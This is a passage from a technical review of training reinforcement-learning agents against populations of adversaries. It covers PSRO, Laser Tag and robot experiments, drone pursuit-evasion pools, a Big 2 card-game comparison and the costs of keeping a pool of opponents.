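Early rounds can also go wrong because the table is small, and its equilibrium may give no probability to an opponent that would be useful to train against. Bighashdel and colleagues call this overfitting to the restricted game. Lanctot and colleagues address it by giving every stored policy a minimum probability. The setting that produced the least exploitable players in their poker experiments would guarantee each of three stored adversaries at least 13 per cent of the episodes, so P3's successor would still get some practice against A1.

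Those experiments used Leduc poker, which is played with a six-card deck, and compared PSRO with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which trains a network to imitate its own average past behavior. PSRO improved faster at first and did better against fixed opponents, but Neural Fictitious Self-Play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because Neural Fictitious Self-Play averages behavior separately in each situation, whereas PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of the game and sticks to it.

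### Swapping adversaries between training runs

To test whether a protagonist has adapted too closely to its own adversary, one can repeat the training with several seeds and swap the adversaries between runs. Lanctot and colleagues did this with pairs of agents that had learned concurrently in Laser Tag, a grid game where two players tag each other with light beams. When an agent met a partner from another run, the pair's combined reward fell by 34 per cent on the smallest map and by 63 and 72 per cent on two others. With a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5, 8.2 and 15 per cent on the same maps.

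The score adds up both players' rewards, so it measures how much the agents relied on a familiar partner, not which of them would win. The effect also depends on the game. In two other grid games, where the players had little need to respond to each other, agents that had learned concurrently lost less than 3 per cent when they changed partners.

In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues applied the same test to simulated robots. They trained the protagonist against either one adversary or a population of adversaries that started from different random weights. Only the adversary drawn for an episode learned from that episode. The adversary added its own motor commands to the protagonist's, up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum.

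Protagonists that trained with one adversary did well against it and very badly against adversaries from other seeds. Those that trained with three generally held up whichever seed the adversaries came from. On its own, this could mean that the three adversaries were weaker, since each got only about a third of the practice. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also tested the robots with altered physics and no adversary. They used one set of altered masses and frictions to choose the training settings (validation) and eight further combinations for the final test. These are the average rewards over ten seeds:

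| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, test | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| Half-cheetah, test | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, test | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

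On Hopper, training with three adversaries raised the validation reward by 73 per cent over training with none. Training with a single adversary lowered it by 7 per cent but nearly doubled the test reward. The gain on Ant was only 1.5 per cent, and one adversary did as well as five on the test.

The last column shows an alternative method that trains without an adversary and instead varies the robot's mass and friction at random. It did best on Hopper and Ant, but it had an advantage because it trained on the same ranges as the validation tests. On the half-cheetah it did far worse than any other method, because the robot became better at running on slippery floors but worse on ordinary ones.

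Vinitsky and colleagues trained Hopper controllers against up to eleven adversaries. Test reward rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to fall. They held the total number of simulation steps constant, so with eleven adversaries, each one learned from only about 9 per cent of the episodes. They suspect that poorly trained adversaries caused the decline but did not test this separately.

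The adversaries in the population all face the same protagonist and earn the same reward for the same attack, so they differ only through their random starting weights and the noise in their training. If they all learn the same attack, the population is no better than a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues found these differences sufficient on their robots, but they had no firm explanation for why populations helped. They also left open whether a single adversary with a random input would do as well.

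### How long an attacker needs

A swapped adversary has never trained against the protagonist it meets, so a new attacker trained against that protagonist is a harder test. Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran this test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They froze their trained policies and counted how many training steps a new attacker needed before it could win. They trained each policy with five seeds and attacked each resulting copy with three attacker seeds.

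In Laser Tag, policies trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost, on average, to attackers trained for fewer than 15 million. Czempin and Gleave then trained protagonists against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more training to beat protagonists that had faced larger populations. When the protagonists had trained against 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play policies.

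This protection required a lot of training because every opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist. Training with n opponents therefore took n + 1 times as many steps as training the protagonist alone. With 80 opponents, the defender needs about 2 billion steps to force an attacker to train for somewhat under 30 million. This may still be worthwhile for a defender who can limit how often outsiders interact with the controller, because an attacker then cannot easily collect experience.

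The result also depends on how long the attacker trains. Attackers trained for 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained policies on average, but attackers' average score against the self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps. The self-play policies therefore looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave think that training an attacker against self-play policies may be less stable, and they found that some of these policies were hard to beat while others were easy.

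In Czempin and Gleave's other game, Simple Push, two opponents were enough. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from that player's movements. A protagonist that trained with two opponents earned about as much under attack as a self-play policy earned against its usual partner, and larger populations, up to 16, brought no noticeable improvement. They suggest that the game allows only a few broad strategies, so a small population can cover them. If so, the number of adversaries a controller needs depends more on how many kinds of attack can hurt it than on the size of its network.

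### Pools in drone pursuit

Three groups have compared training against the latest opponent with training against a pool on drones that chase each other. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained a pursuer and an evader in turns. In one version, the learner faced only the latest opponent. In the other, it met an older opponent with probability 0.75. The pursuer started with three scripted evaders and then moved on to learned ones. The table shows how often it caught each scripted evader, in per cent, when that evader first joined the training and after all six stages:

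| Scripted evader | Pool, first | Pool, end | Latest only, first | Latest only, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 98 | 98 | 98 | 64 |
| Circling | 97 | 100 | 99 | 81 |
| Fleeing | 89 | 81 | 92 | 47 |

Without the pool, the pursuer's success rate against a hovering drone fell by a third. This is good evidence of forgetting, because the scripted evaders stayed the same throughout and the pool-trained pursuer kept its success against them. However, even with the pool, success against the fleeing evader fell from 89 to 68 per cent from one stage to the next before partly recovering, which contradicts the paper's claim of steady improvement.

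A 2026 revision of the paper compares three rules for choosing opponents, over 13 generations and three seeds. The prioritised rule draws 70 per cent of opponents uniformly and 30 per cent in proportion to the square of their difficulty. Each method's score is the lower of its final pursuer's and final evader's win rates against the other two methods' final drones. The average scores were 0.59 for the prioritised pool, 0.40 for the uniform pool and 0.27 for training against only the latest opponent. The ranking was the same from 60 other starting positions, with scores of 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15.

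The scoring exaggerates these gaps a little. No method is scored against its own drones, so the best method is never tested against the strongest opponents, while the weakest method always is. The scores also do not measure exploitability, because no one trained a new opponent against each frozen policy.

A learner can forget an opponent even when that opponent stays in the pool. The prioritised pursuer caught the hovering evader less often than the uniform pursuer did. The sampling rule gave the hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders one shared score, so success against the moving ones could reduce practice against the hovering one. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave the hovering evader its own score in three extra runs, the pursuer caught it reliably again.

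They also flew the policies on small real drones. The prioritised pursuer caught the latest-only evader in all three of their flights. But the latest-only pursuer also caught the prioritised evader in two of three, so these few flights do not confirm the ranking from simulation.

Tang and colleagues measured the share of time that the pursuer kept the evader in view. Under concurrent self-play, this share swung widely at first and ended above 90 per cent in every seed, because the evader had become bad at evading. A scripted pursuer could keep it in view only 6 per cent of the time after 10,000 training steps, but 50 per cent after 30,000. The trained pursuer was not especially good, since it kept a simple scripted evader in view only 42 per cent of the time.

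With a uniform pool, both sides kept improving. Over seven rounds, the share of time that a scripted pursuer had the learned evader in view fell from 12 to 5 per cent, while the share of time that the learned pursuer had a scripted evader in view rose from 28 to 81 per cent. The paper's text attributes that rise to the evader, but an evader that spends more time in view is doing worse, so the figures make sense only for the pursuer.

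Prioritised sampling produced an even stronger pursuer, which kept the scripted evader in view 88 per cent of the time and every stored learned evader in view more than 82 per cent of the time. But as the evader specialised, it became worse at hiding from the scripted pursuer, which could see it 8 per cent of the time after the first round, 58 per cent in the middle of training and 30 per cent at the end. Tang and colleagues call the loss slight, but a scripted evader was in view only 16 per cent of the time. We cannot tell from their results which prioritised rule works best, because the drones favour opponents they already beat in one passage and opponents they fail against in another.

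Gavin and Bronz found no such cost. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 episodes in which three pursuers caught the evader:

| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest | Evader trained against pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted evader | 65.2 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
| The latest evader | 69.3 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| A prioritised pool | 88.1 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The pool-trained pursuers did best against every evader, including the scripted one. Their 93.3 per cent success rate against the evader from latest-only training is the most informative figure, because that evader came from a separate training run. The pool also produced the evader that was hardest for the other pursuers to catch. It still escaped the pursuers it trained with in only 3.4 per cent of episodes, but it was outnumbered three to one. The evaluation used enough episodes that luck had little effect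 on the results, but it did not measure how much the policies would vary with another training seed.

### A card game where the pool did worse

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, reports the opposite result for Big 2, a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. Patwa trained one PPO policy against copies of its current self and another against older checkpoints from its own training. Each policy was then tested against three copies of the strongest scripted player. The policy trained against its current self won 43.5 per cent of its games, and the one trained against checkpoints won 40.6 per cent. A player as strong as the scripted ones would win 25 per cent.

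Patwa's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already punish, so games against them use up training time without teaching it much. The training budget was small, at 320,000 games on a laptop, and Patwa expects that a pool might improve robustness in a longer run. It is reasonable to think that a pool's value depends on the budget, because a learner that has not yet mastered the basics has few old skills to protect.

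The evidence for it is weak, however. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the 2.9-point gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and each method was trained with only one seed. The current policy did better against all three scripted players, both with PPO and with a different learning method that Patwa tried, but these six comparisons come from only two pairs of training runs.

The amount of training data may also have differed. When the current policy played all four seats, it learned from every seat. If checkpoints filled the other three seats in the pool version, the learner got only about a quarter as many decisions from each game. Because the scripted players do not adapt, the experiment measures general strength but not which policy a new opponent could exploit more easily.

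### What a pool costs

Storage is usually the least demanding part of keeping old opponents. The drone policies of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues have roughly a quarter of a million weights each, so one takes up about a megabyte and a thousand would take up about a gigabyte. Adversaries that are still learning need much more memory, and Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven because their machines ran out.

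Diluted practice against each opponent is a more serious problem. A batch of 2,048 steps contains about ten 200-step episodes. If the learner draws uniformly from 50 opponents, any one of them is missing from about 82 per cent of batches. Several updates in a row may therefore include no practice against that opponent. Larger batches help, as does drawing difficult opponents more often, but the second method requires the learner to keep measuring which opponents are difficult. In the 2026 quadrotor experiments, this measuring added about 6 per cent to the simulation steps.

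A rule that favors difficult opponents can also waste time on impossible ones. If no controller can withstand an adversary, the learner's score against it stays at 0 and the rule keeps choosing it. A weight such as x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate, would avoid this because it is largest for opponents that the learner beats half the time. But it would also give zero weight to a beatable opponent that the learner has completely forgotten how to beat.

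PSRO needs results for every pairing of opposing policies, so its table grows with the square of the number of policies on each side. Thirteen policies per side make 169 pairings, and a hundred make 10,000. At 1,000 episodes per pairing, filling the larger table takes 10 million episodes without training any policy. The table grows even faster with more than two players. Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version avoids the table by estimating each policy's value during training, but loses some accuracy.

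The table also has to be accurate, because small errors can change its equilibrium a great deal. If the simulations in the sensor example gave P3 a return of 5 against A3 instead of 6, P3's share of the protagonist mixture would fall from seven-eighths to zero, and P2's would rise from zero to seven-ninths. The value of the table would fall only from 5.625 to 5.33, so a designer who watched that number alone would not notice the change in the mixture.

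No choice of weights helps if the pool lacks the relevant attack. Engineers can add some opponents by hand, as Singh did with a random player, but this may not be enough. The wind farm's SSP controller eventually lost its skill in clean conditions even though its pool included ordinary sensor noise. Adding more learned adversaries can cover more attacks, but only of the kinds the designer allows. For example, the adversaries that Vinitsky and colleagues trained could all push on the motors, but none could falsify a sensor.
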